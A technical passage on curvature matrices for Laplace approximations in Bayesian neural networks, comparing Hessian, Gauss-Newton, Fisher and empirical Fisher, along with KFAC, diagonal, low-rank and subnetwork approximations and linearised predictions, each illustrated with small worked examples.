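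Some papers mistakenly add a fourth condition, that the network uses ReLU units. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input but not in all its weights together, so its second derivatives with respect to the weights need not be zero, and the extra term need not vanish. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in a footnote to *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, and Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, claim that these derivatives are zero and the term vanishes.

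The smallest counterexample has one weight in each of two layers. While its hidden unit is active, the network computes

$$f=w_2w_1x,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_1^2}=\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_2^2}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_1\,\partial w_2}=x$$

The second derivatives are zero within each layer but not between layers. Take $x=1$, both weights equal to 1, a label of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1. The residual is 0.5, and the two matrices are

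$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $G$ are 2 and 0, and those of $H$ are 2.5 and −0.5. The supposedly absent term therefore gives $H$ a negative eigenvalue in a network with two weights.

The claim does hold for each layer separately, as *Beyond Folklore* (2019) explains. With the other layers held constant, the output is locally linear in one layer's weights, so the GGN gives the exact Hessian block for that layer. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) calls the second sum "block-hollow", meaning its diagonal blocks are zero, and adds that about half of its nonzero eigenvalues are negative.

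The error in the footnote does not affect methods such as KFAC that keep only the blocks within layers, since they discard everything between layers. It can matter for a method that uses the full matrix, even after training has converged. In the previous section's example of two weights with 100 observations at $x=1$, weight decay leaves both weights at about 0.995, and the residuals add up to −1, an average of only −0.01 per observation. In the flat direction, where one weight rises as the other falls, the GGN has zero curvature but the Hessian has a curvature of 1, which equals the prior precision. The full Hessian would therefore give a standard deviation of 0.71 in that direction, compared with 1 for the GGN. A small residual term can matter where the prior is the only other source of curvature, though it is negligible where the data contribute a large curvature.

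### From the GGN to the Fisher

The Fisher information matrix is an average over labels drawn from the model itself. For a single input, the input Fisher is

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,w)}\!\left[\nabla_w\log p(y\mid x,w)\;\nabla_w\log p(y\mid x,w)^\top\right]$$

and the dataset Fisher is its average over the training inputs, $F_D=\frac1N\sum_n F(x_n)$. Many papers, including those by Daxberger and Kunstner and their colleagues, define the Fisher as a sum instead. The Laplace approximation needs the sum, $NF_D$. With 50,000 images, leaving out the factor of $N$ would give the whole dataset the weight of one image.

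The gradient of the log probability with respect to the weights is the Jacobian, transposed, times the gradient with respect to the outputs. Substituting this into the definition gives the change of variables

$$F(x)=J(x)^\top F_{\text{output}}\,J(x)$$

where $F_{\text{output}}$ is the Fisher information of the output distribution with respect to the network's outputs. This matrix is tiny, with ten rows and ten columns for ten classes, and one can write it down directly. In softmax classification it is the covariance matrix of the label, coded as a vector with a single 1:

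$$F_{\text{output}}=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$$

For a Gaussian output with variance $\sigma^2$ it is $1/\sigma^2$ times the identity. Both are the same as $\Lambda$, so $NF_D=G$.

This holds because the observed label does not affect $\Lambda$. In the softmax loss, $-f_y+\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$, the label appears only in the first term, which is linear in the logits, so its second derivative is zero. Averaging the Hessian over labels drawn from the model therefore leaves $\Lambda$ unchanged and removes the other part of the Hessian, because the residuals average to zero over those labels.

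*Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) restricts the equality to exponential-family models, such as the softmax and the Gaussian, and requires the network to output their natural parameters. Many regression networks fail the second requirement because they output a mean $\mu$ and a log variance $\gamma$ to represent noise that differs between inputs. Martens shows that their loss is not convex in these outputs. At $\mu=\gamma=0$ with a label of 2, the Hessian with respect to the outputs has a determinant of −2 and hence a negative eigenvalue. The Fisher for these outputs is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.5, so it is still usable as curvature.

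With $r$ for the vector of residuals on one training example, the four matrices differ as follows:

| Matrix | Contribution of one example | Labels | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | $J^\top\Lambda J+\sum_k r_k\nabla_w^2 f_k$ | Observed | Possible |
| GGN | $J^\top\Lambda J$ | Irrelevant for softmax and fixed-variance Gaussian outputs | None if the loss is convex in the outputs |
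| Fisher | $J^\top\,\mathbb{E}[rr^\top]\,J$ | Drawn from the model | None |
| Empirical Fisher | $J^\top rr^\top J$ | Observed | None |

### How far a weight change moves a prediction

The Fisher also has a meaning that does not involve training labels. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a small change $dw$ in the weights, the divergence between the old and new predictions at $x$ is

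$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,w)}\!\left[\log p(y\mid x,w)-\log p(y\mid x,w+dw)\right]$$

Expand the second logarithm to second order. The constant terms cancel. The first-order term is the average gradient of the log probability, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. The second-order term contains the average of $-\nabla_w^2\log p$, and this average is another expression for the Fisher. The result is

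$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,dw^\top F(x)\,dw$$

Sharma and colleagues print this formula without the half, which rescales the divergence at every input equally.

If a weight change raises one logit of a two-class prediction at 50 percent by 0.2, the formula gives $\tfrac12\times0.25\times0.2^2=0.005$, and the exact divergence is 0.00499. The approximation can be poor for larger changes. If a prediction starts at 99.9 percent and one logit moves by 10, enough to reverse the decision, the formula gives 0.05 but the exact value is 3.1. The curvature at a confident prediction is very small, so the formula does not account for how sharply the probabilities change once the logits are close.

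### Saturated predictions

For two classes, the output curvature at 50 percent and at 99.9 percent is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.001&-0.001\\-0.001&0.001\end{pmatrix}$$

to three decimal places. The entries shrink by a factor of 250, and they tend to zero as the probability approaches 1. At that point small changes in the logits no longer affect the probabilities, and the prediction is said to be saturated. A Gaussian output with constant variance never saturates, since its curvature is $1/\sigma^2$ whatever the prediction.

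Saturated predictions on the training set make the posterior wider. If the Jacobians are equal, 50,000 images predicted with 99.9 percent confidence contribute as much curvature as 200 images predicted with 50 percent confidence. The posterior of a classifier that has memorised its training images may therefore depend largely on the prior.

It also weakens the argument that a good fit makes the GGN accurate. In regression, $\Lambda$ stays constant as the residuals shrink, but in classification both shrink together. When the model assigns 99.9 percent probability to the correct class, the residuals and the entries of $\Lambda$ are both about 0.001. The absolute gap between the Hessian and the GGN therefore shrinks, but the gap relative to the GGN may not shrink.

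When the output saturates, the Fisher information at a new input can be small even if the prediction is fragile. Hein and colleagues proved that as almost any input to a ReLU network is scaled up, the logit gap eventually grows in proportion to the scale. The output curvature then falls exponentially, while the squared Jacobian grows at most quadratically, so the input Fisher tends to zero. An input very far from the training data can thus have almost no Fisher information, even though the data do not support its prediction.

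### Two opposite readings

A large dataset Fisher is a reason to trust a prediction, because it means that small weight changes would disturb many training predictions, so the training data determines the weights well. A large input Fisher is a reason to doubt the prediction at that input, because it means that small weight changes would disturb it. Both use the same formula for each input.

The classifier with two pixels from the first section shows both readings. Suppose that the first pixel was lit and the second black in all of 1,000 training images, and that the trained weights are 4 and 0. Confidence on these images is 98 percent, which gives an output curvature of 0.0177. For the training data and for a new image with both pixels lit, the matrices are

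$$F_D=\begin{pmatrix}0.0177&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad F(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0.0177&0.0177\\0.0177&0.0177\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower-right entry of $F_D$ is zero, so the second weight keeps its prior standard deviation of 3, while the first weight's standard deviation is 0.24. The lower-right entry of $F(x)$ is 0.0177, so the new prediction depends on the second weight. Epistemic uncertainty is high here because the prediction is sensitive to a weight that the data did not constrain.

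The input Fisher alone cannot establish this. The training images have the same sensitivity to the first weight, which the data determines well. A pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 also has a large output curvature because its probabilities are near 50 percent, but its uncertainty is aleatoric. Some OOD scores combine the two Fishers. Others use only the input Fisher and assume that unfamiliar inputs have unusual values of it.

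Some papers also use the name "Fisher information" for quantities based on derivatives with respect to something other than the weights. In *Fisher-Preserving Guidance*, Ren, Bi and colleagues (2026) study robots that choose actions with a diffusion model, which generates an action by removing noise in steps. They take the derivative of the action with respect to features computed from the camera images and the goal, describe its squared size as an approximation to Fisher information, and treat large values as uncertainty. This quantity measures sensitivity to what the robot observes and has no direct connection to how well the training data determined the network's weights.

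### The empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher replaces labels drawn from the model with the observed ones:

$$\tilde F=\sum_n \nabla_w\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\;\nabla_w\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)^\top$$

The empirical Fisher is convenient because training already computes gradients at the observed labels, and it remains in use. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, contrasts the true Fisher used in KFAC with the empirical Fisher used in a method named TrackStar. The terminology is inconsistent, as some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, because it averages over observed inputs.

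Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher is not a sound substitute for curvature. In regression with unit noise variance, the Fisher is $\sum_n J_n^\top J_n$, while the empirical Fisher is $\sum_n r_n^2J_n^\top J_n$. As the fit improves, the residuals $r_n$ shrink and the empirical Fisher goes to zero, but the Hessian approaches the Fisher, which does not go to zero. Martens gives a simple example, a model with output $w$, a single label of 0 and unit noise variance. Its curvature is 1 everywhere, but its empirical Fisher is $w^2$, which is zero at the best fit, $w = 0$.

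Kunstner and colleagues examine two defences of the empirical Fisher. One is that it is formally a GGN, which is true if the softmax counts as part of the network and only the logarithm as the loss. They reply that this choice discards the wrong curvature. A GGN is usually trusted because the term it discards vanishes with a perfect fit, but here that term remains because the derivative of the logarithm is never zero at a probability.

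The other defence, that the two Fishers agree once the model fits well, holds if the model can represent the true label probabilities and there is enough data to find them. Reaching a minimum of the loss is not enough. Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong at the minimum in logistic regression problems whose assumptions were violated, even though those models classified at least 85 percent of examples correctly, compared with 73 percent for the model whose assumptions held. Large networks also fit nearly every training label, which drives the individual gradients towards zero. This contradicts Sharma and colleagues' expectation that the two matrices are closely aligned in trained networks.

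The experiments by Kunstner and colleagues concern training algorithms, but the choice between the Fisher and the empirical Fisher can also matter for uncertainty. In the earlier coin example, with ten heads in ten tosses and a prior standard deviation of 3, the Fisher is 0.35 and gives the 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 0.998. The empirical Fisher is 0.013 and gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.9999, as if the ten tosses had taught us almost nothing. But with nine heads in ten tosses and a flat prior, both matrices equal 0.9, because the fitted probability of heads matches the observed frequency.

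The empirical Fisher can also misrepresent which parameter directions the data determine well. Suppose a two-class network gives 99.9 percent probability to the true class for each of 1,001 images, one of which is mislabelled. The mislabelled image counts about a thousand times as much as all the others together in the empirical Fisher, but the same as any other image in the Fisher. Tuning the prior precision changes the overall balance between prior and data but cannot correct this weighting.

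An optimiser can partly correct for a wrong overall scale in the curvature by adjusting its step size, but the Laplace approximation adds the curvature to the prior precision and inverts the sum, so the error carries over into the covariance. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher, so there is little reason to accept the error.

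## Approximating the curvature of a large network

A network with 10 million weights has a curvature matrix with $10^{14}$ entries, one for every pair of weights. In 32-bit numbers that takes about 400 terabytes, or half as much if one uses the symmetry of the matrix. Inverting it would take on the order of $10^{21}$ operations. Keeping only the entries within each layer is not enough of a saving, as *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023) points out. Suppose the 10 million weights form ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, followed by a small output layer for ten classes. The main options then need roughly the following storage:

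| What is stored | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $10^{14}$ | 400 TB |
| One full block per layer | $10^{13}$ | 40 TB |
| Top 50 eigenvectors | $5\times10^{8}$ | 2 GB |
| Full matrix for 10,000 chosen weights | $10^{8}$ | 400 MB |
| Two small matrices per layer (KFAC) | $2\times10^{7}$ | 80 MB |
| Diagonal only | $10^{7}$ | 40 MB |

All the approximations that need less computation than the full curvature matrix discard some of the curvature. Depending on what they discard, the error bars are too wide or too narrow, by an amount that varies with the input.

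### The diagonal

The diagonal approximation, which Denker and LeCun already used, keeps one curvature value per weight and sets all other entries to zero. Inverting the matrix then only means taking the reciprocal of each entry. (Replacing the curvature by a multiple of the identity is cruder still.)

The diagonal contains no information about how weights compensate for one another. Take a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with two pixels that were both lit in all 100 training images, a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1. The exact posterior precision and its diagonal are

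$$A=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{diag}(A)=\begin{pmatrix}101&0\\0&101\end{pmatrix}$$

The training data determines the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The exact variance is 1/201 in the direction that raises both weights equally and 1 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. The diagonal approximation gives 1/101 in both directions, which is about twice the exact variance in the first direction and 1/101 of it in the second.

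This error can reverse a ranking of inputs by uncertainty. The exact standard deviation of the output is 0.10 for a familiar image with both pixels lit and 0.71 for a new image with only the first pixel lit. The diagonal approximation gives 0.14 for the familiar image and 0.10 for the new one.

Keeping only the diagonal of $A$ can underestimate the variance of a single weight but never overestimate it. The reciprocal of a diagonal entry is the variance the weight would have if all other weights were known exactly, and this cannot exceed its variance under the full Gaussian.

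### Two small matrices per layer

KFAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps much of the correlation within each layer for about twice the storage of the diagonal. Martens and Grosse developed it to speed up training. A linear layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $s=Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log probability with respect to $s$. As the appendices to *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) set out, backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to $W$ as $g\,a^\top$, a column times a row. Stacking the columns of this matrix gives the vector $a\otimes g$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of its first factor with that entry times the whole second factor. The layer's block of the input Fisher is therefore

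$$\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[(a\otimes g)(a\otimes g)^\top\right]=aa^\top\otimes R(x),\qquad R(x)=\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[gg^\top\right]$$

The activations come out of the average because they don't depend on the label. Up to this point the calculation is exact. But the Laplace approximation needs the sum over all training inputs, and a sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. KFAC replaces it with one anyway, by averaging each factor separately:

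$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_na_n^\top\otimes R(x_n)\;\approx\;N\,Q\otimes R,\qquad Q=\frac1N\sum_n a_na_n^\top,\quad R=\frac1N\sum_n R(x_n)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $Q$ and $R$ have a million entries each, compared with $10^{12}$ for the full block. Inverting the approximation also takes less computation, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. A convolutional layer needs a further approximation because it applies the same weights at many positions, so even a single image contributes a sum over those positions.

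In the example with two correlated pixels, KFAC reproduces the data curvature exactly because $R(x)$ is the same for every image. KFAC is inaccurate when $R(x)$ varies together with the activations. Suppose a classifier with one logit is trained on 100 images with only the first pixel lit, which it predicts with 50 percent confidence, and 100 with only the second lit, which it predicts with 99.9 percent confidence. The data curvature is 25 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. KFAC uses the average output curvature for both weights and gives about 12.5 for each. With a prior precision of 1, this nearly doubles the variance of the first weight and cuts that of the second from 0.91 to 0.07, so the second weight looks well determined even though only saturated predictions depended on it.

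KFAC also drops all correlations between layers. In the earlier model with output $w_1w_2x$, suppose both weights equal 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount then leaves the training predictions unchanged to first order. With 100 observations, the posterior precision in this direction is 1 under the full GGN, all of it from the prior, but 101 under KFAC. Ignoring these correlations therefore narrows the posterior in directions where one layer could compensate for another.

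The prior causes a further difficulty, since $N\,Q\otimes R+\delta I$ is no longer a Kronecker product. A shortcut borrowed from optimisation adds part of the prior to each factor:

$$(\sqrt N\,Q+\sqrt\delta\,I)\otimes(\sqrt N\,R+\sqrt\delta\,I)=N\,Q\otimes R+\delta I+\sqrt{N\delta}\,(Q\otimes I+I\otimes R)$$

The last term should not be there, and it can only add precision. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) warns that the shortcut makes the posterior artificially concentrated. In the example with two correlated pixels, the shortcut raises the precision of the undetermined direction from 1 to 11 and lowers the standard deviation for the new image from 0.71 to 0.22.

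The shortcut is attractive because the weights of a layer then follow a matrix normal distribution, the form used in *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), and sampling them takes only two small matrix multiplications. The distortion is avoidable, however, because the exact eigenvalues of the sum are $Nq_ir_j+\delta$, where $q_i$ and $r_j$ are the eigenvalues of $Q$ and $R$, and finding them requires decomposing only these two small matrices.

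### How KFAC reached the Laplace approximation

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) used KFAC for the Laplace approximation in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*. Antorán and colleagues credit them as the first to apply KFAC to the GGN of a neural network in this way, which made the Laplace approximation practical for modern architectures. The method is applied after training, without changing how the network is trained. It computes two square matrices for each layer, one with a row for each input and the other with a row for each output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the two matrices contain 1.01 million numbers, while the layer's full block contains 10 billion.

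Ritter et al. compared this posterior with a diagonal Laplace approximation and with Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units and observing how the prediction changes. The KFAC version gave better uncertainty estimates on OOD data and was more robust to simple adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause a mistake. They also tested the KFAC version on a convolutional network that was state of the art at the time. According to *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021), Ritter et al. were the first to point out that the diagonal approximation fails when weights covary strongly, as in the example with two correlated pixels.

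In a second paper that year, *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) applied the same curvature approximation to a network's tendency to forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. They used the Laplace posterior from past tasks to penalize changes to the weights, with stronger penalties on weights that mattered more to those tasks. Test accuracy stayed above 90 percent over a sequence of 50 tasks, each with the pixels of the MNIST digits shuffled differently. The result shows that the factors identify weights that past predictions depend on, but it doesn't test whether the posterior is wide enough on unfamiliar inputs.

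### Treating most weights as known

Another way to shrink the matrix is to fix most of the weights at their trained values. Last-layer Laplace fixes everything except the final linear layer. With 1,000 features and ten classes, 10,000 weights remain, few enough for a full matrix. With 1,000 classes, a million remain, and the last layer needs a KFAC or diagonal approximation. Daxberger and colleagues made last-layer Laplace the default in their library. Their subnetwork Laplace instead selects weights from anywhere in the network. For fine-tuned language models, another natural subset is the low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added during fine-tuning.

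Fixing weights can only narrow the error bars, provided that the prior precision stays the same and the network is treated as linear in its weights. For an output whose derivatives with respect to the weights form the row vector $j$, the variance can be written as

$$j\,A^{-1}j^\top=\max_{\Delta\neq0}\frac{(j\Delta)^2}{\Delta^\top A\,\Delta}$$

This variance is the largest squared change in the output that a weight change $\Delta$ can produce, relative to the penalty that the fit and the prior place on $\Delta$. Fixing some weights restricts the choice of $\Delta$, so the variance can only fall or stay the same. Retuning the prior precision can widen the error bars again, but the fixed weights still contribute no uncertainty. For instance, last-layer Laplace gives two images with the same final features the same variance, even if the images are very different. Pearce and colleagues found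 that this kind of overlap causes many of the failures of softmax confidence, and it also affects last-layer Laplace.

The usual rule for choosing a subnetwork is to keep the weights with the largest posterior variances. Computing those variances exactly would require the inverse that the method is meant to avoid, so in practice the selection uses a diagonal approximation, which misjudges correlated weights. The weights that are kept also get too little variance. If only $w_1$ is kept in the correlated-pixel example, its variance is 1/101 instead of 0.50, because $w_2$ is fixed and can no longer compensate for changes in $w_1$. The prediction for an image with only the second pixel lit then has no uncertainty.

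### Multiplying without storing

Many calculations need only the product of the curvature matrix with a vector, and a computer can find this product without forming the matrix:

$$Gv=\sum_{n=1}^{N}J(x_n)^\top\bigl(\Lambda_n\,(J(x_n)\,v)\bigr)$$

Forward-mode automatic differentiation first computes $J(x_n)v$, the rate at which the outputs change when the weights move along $v$, alongside the ordinary prediction. Multiplying the result by the small matrix $\Lambda_n$ is trivial, and ordinary backpropagation then multiplies by the transposed Jacobian. Each example takes about one forward and one backward pass, and the memory needed is a few vectors with one entry per weight. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, checked the calculation on a network with 2,701 weights, small enough to build $G$ explicitly. The result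 differed from the explicit product by about $10^{-8}$.

Nothing has been discarded so far, and one can even sample from the full Gaussian this way. Draw standard normal vectors $\varepsilon_0,\dots,\varepsilon_N$ and form

$$b=\sqrt\delta\,\varepsilon_0+\sum_n J(x_n)^\top\Lambda_n^{1/2}\varepsilon_n$$

The covariance of $b$ is $\delta I+G=A$, so the solution $z$ of $Az=b$ has covariance $A^{-1}AA^{-1}=A^{-1}$, which is the covariance of the posterior. The conjugate gradient method can solve for $z$ using only products with $A$. It is slow, because each product takes a full pass through the data and each sample may need hundreds of products. The same method can compute the variance $j\,A^{-1}j^\top$ at one input, but stopping it early underestimates the variance. Researchers have scaled similar sampling methods to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

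### Keeping the top eigenvectors

The Lanczos algorithm can find the directions of greatest curvature using only products with $G$. It starts from a random vector, multiplies by $G$ repeatedly and makes each new vector perpendicular to the previous ones. Directions with large eigenvalues soon dominate, and the eigenvalues of a small matrix built during the process approximate the largest eigenvalues of $G$. Edeling and Coveney ran ten more steps than the number of eigenvectors they wanted, so 50 eigenvectors would take 60 products.

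With the eigenvectors as the columns of $U$ and their eigenvalues on the diagonal of $S$, the posterior precision becomes

$$A\approx USU^\top+\delta I$$

The variance is $1/(s_i+\delta)$ along a kept eigenvector and $1/\delta$ in every other direction. The low-rank approximation therefore widens the posterior, because it treats weakly constrained directions as if the data had not constrained them at all. No dropped eigenvalue exceeds the smallest kept one, $s_{\min}$, so the variance in a dropped direction is too large by a factor of at most $(s_{\min}+\delta)/\delta$. When $s_{\min}$ has fallen to the prior precision $\delta$, this bound is 2, and keeping more eigenvectors improves the approximation little.

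Storage is the main practical limit, because each eigenvector has one entry for every weight in the network. The detection methods SCOD and Sketched Lanczos reduce storage with sketching, a form of random compression. Other work combines low-rank and Kronecker approximations, and the 2021 survey reports a low-rank sparsification technique that handles data on the scale of ImageNet.

### A library built on products

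The software by Daxberger and colleagues is written for PyTorch. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) presents a counterpart for JAX, another framework for numerical computing. The laplax library represents every curvature matrix as a function that multiplies the matrix by a vector. From this function, it can build the full matrix, its diagonal or a low-rank approximation that keeps the prior precision in the dropped directions. It adds the prior only after computing the curvature, so trying another prior precision needs no new pass through the data. The library did not yet include KFAC at publication.

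An approximation that takes little memory to store can still take a lot of computation to find. To find the diagonal, laplax multiplies the curvature matrix by one unit vector per weight. For 10 million weights this would take 10 million products, whereas finding 50 eigenvectors takes about 60.

Weber and colleagues compared the options on noisy samples of a sine curve, using a small network with 50 hidden units per layer. They tuned the prior precision either to maximise the evidence or to minimise the negative log-likelihood. The search was either over a grid or by gradient descent, which also tuned the noise variance. The table gives the resulting negative log-likelihoods for linearised predictions (lower is better):

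| Curvature | Evidence, grid | Likelihood, grid | Evidence, gradient | Likelihood, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, last layer only | 1.53 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Full, all weights | 0.85 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Diagonal | 0.77 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 2.58 |
| Top eigenvectors | 0.94 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The diagonal approximation ranked first under one tuning method and last under the other three. The last-layer approximation beat the full matrix under three of the four methods, so keeping more of the curvature did not reliably give better predictions. Weber and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of the software, not a benchmark, and one sine curve cannot settle which approximation is best. But it shows that the ranking of curvature approximations can depend on how the prior precision was tuned.

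### Active subspaces

Edeling and Coveney's method also computes the top eigenvectors of the GGN, but it lets the weights vary only along them. The variance in all other directions is zero instead of $1/\delta$, so dropping directions narrows the posterior, whereas in laplax it widens it. With the two correlated pixels, a one-dimensional subspace would keep the direction that raises both weights and drop the one that the data left undetermined. The new image with one pixel lit would then get a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of the exact 0.71.

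Edeling and Coveney also give the data less weight. Their alternative to the standard posterior replaces the loss summed over training examples with the mean loss, so the whole training set has the weight of a single example. They argue that with the summed loss, the posterior becomes so narrow along the leading directions that a small subspace has almost no uncertainty left.

The number of directions was chosen by adding eigenvectors until the 90 percent intervals covered at least 90 percent of held-out labels. On a noisy curve made of two sine waves, with the 2,701-weight network and 50 training points, this took 2 directions with the mean loss and 31 with the summed loss. With 1,000 points, the mean loss still needed 2, while the summed loss needed 43 and gave a visibly worse average prediction. Linearising the network fixed the average prediction but not the coverage. With 50 directions,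 the nominal 95 percent intervals covered about 75 percent of the labels for 100 training points and 40 percent for 1,000.

Much of this gap may arise because the intervals describe only how the network's output varies with its weights, while the labels they were tested on also contain noise. In a linearised model with $d$ directions and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the output variance under the summed loss, averaged over the training inputs, is at most $d\sigma^2/N$. For 50 directions and 1,000 points, two standard deviations come to at most $0.45\sigma$ on average. An interval extending that far on either side of a perfect prediction would cover about 35 percent of noisy labels, close to the 40 percent observed, so a correct epistemic interval would be expected to have low coverage here. Under the mean loss the limit is $d\sigma^2$, so two directions are enough to match the noise however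 much data there is. The mean-loss interval therefore covers the labels because its weight uncertainty is large enough to make up for the noise it leaves out, and it does not shrink as data accumulates, although epistemic uncertainty should.

A larger test used a network with about a million weights to predict the strength of concrete from 1,030 samples with eight input features. Using the mean loss gave the target coverage with 3 directions, while using the summed loss covered only about 60 percent of held-out samples with 50 directions. In the three-dimensional subspace, 1,000 of the million weights accounted for about 95 percent of the curvature. This gives some support to the idea behind subnetwork methods, but these are the weights that the predictions depend on most, which are not necessarily the most uncertain ones.

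The last test used a recurrent network with 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. Edeling and Coveney estimated the eigenvectors from 2,000 of its 1.25 million training strings. With the original weights, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. Sampling weights under the summed loss left this number almost unchanged, at 8,709 to 8,753. Under the mean loss, it fell to 6,863 with one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. Some of the valid molecules generated with three directions were chemically implausible. Edeling and Coveney call this a sensitivity study and had not expected better predictions, since the network was already reasonably calibrated. None of the three tests measured OOD detection, where the missing variance outside the subspace would matter most.

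## From uncertain weights to uncertain predictions

The Laplace Gaussian describes which weights are plausible, but the user of a network needs to know which predictions are. The prediction for a new input $x$ should average over the plausible weight settings, each counted in proportion to its probability. With the Gaussian $q(w)$, which has mean $w_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $\Sigma=A^{-1}$, in place of the exact posterior, the average is

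$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\int p(y\mid x,w)\,q(w)\,dw$$

This integral has no closed form for a neural network. The most direct approximation is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws several weight settings from $q(w)$, runs the full network with each one, and averages the resulting probabilities. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, and Daxberger and colleagues describe 10 or 20 draws as standard practice.

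The alternative is the linearised predictive, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion in the weights, $f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)$. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so the outputs have a known distribution and no weights need to be sampled:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)\sim\mathcal N\!\left(f(x,w_{\text{MAP}}),\;J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\right)$$

The mean is the trained network's output. The covariance has one row and one column per output, so it is a $10 \times 10$ matrix for ten classes, however many weights the network has. In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive covariance is the sum of this covariance, which is the epistemic part, and $\sigma^2I$, which is the aleatoric part.

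In the two-pixel classifier, the Jacobian of the logit is $(x_1,x_2)$. After 1,000 training images with only the first pixel lit, the weights have variances of 0.056 and 9. An image like the training images has a logit variance of 0.056, and an image with both pixels lit has a logit variance of 9.06. The scores in the next section reduce this covariance to a single number.

### Why sampled networks predict badly

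The linearised predictive can be more accurate than sampling the full network, even though linearising adds an approximation. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) compared the two on nine standard regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer. The linearised predictive gave held-out labels a higher likelihood on all nine.

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) points out that the GGN comes from linearizing the network, so a covariance $\Sigma$ computed from it describes plausible weights for the linearized model. Using those weights in the original network combines the linearized model's posterior with the original network's predictions.

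Their smallest example has one input, two weights and the logit $5\tanh(wx+b)$. The label is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$, so only positive slopes $w$ fit the data. The exact posterior is skewed and gives negative slopes no appreciable probability, but the Gaussian is symmetric and extends into them. Suppose training ends at $w=1$ and $b=0$, and a draw from the Gaussian changes $w$ to $-1$. At $x=2$, the trained network has a logit of 4.8. With the drawn weight, the full network has a logit of −4.8, a confident prediction of the wrong class for an easy input. The linear expansion gives 3.4, or a probability of 97 percent for the right class. At $x=0.5$, close to the step, the draw changes the linear expansion's logit from 2.3 to −1.6, so the expansion still represents the uncertainty about where the step lies.

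Immer and colleagues then compared the methods on image classifiers, including some trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They used the same KFAC posterior for sampling and for linearisation. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, so lower is better.

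| Prediction method | Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-10 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 91.39 | 0.017 | 80.92 | 0.605 | 0.066 |
| Sampled weights | 84.42 | 0.411 | 21.74 | 2.114 | 0.095 |
| Sampled weights, narrowed posterior | 91.20 | 0.024 | 80.78 | 0.588 | 0.052 |
| Linearised | 92.25 | 0.012 | 81.37 | 0.601 | 0.084 |

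Sampling raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's negative log-likelihood to 2.114, close to the 2.303 of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. The classifier's ECE was reasonably good only because its confidence was nearly as low as its accuracy.

The KFAC shortcut described in the previous section produces the narrowed posterior in the third row by adding precision that comes from neither the data nor the prior. Immer and colleagues argue that this accidental narrowing is why Ritter and colleagues could sample from their posterior without ruining the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the narrowed posterior even gave better likelihood and calibration than linearisation.

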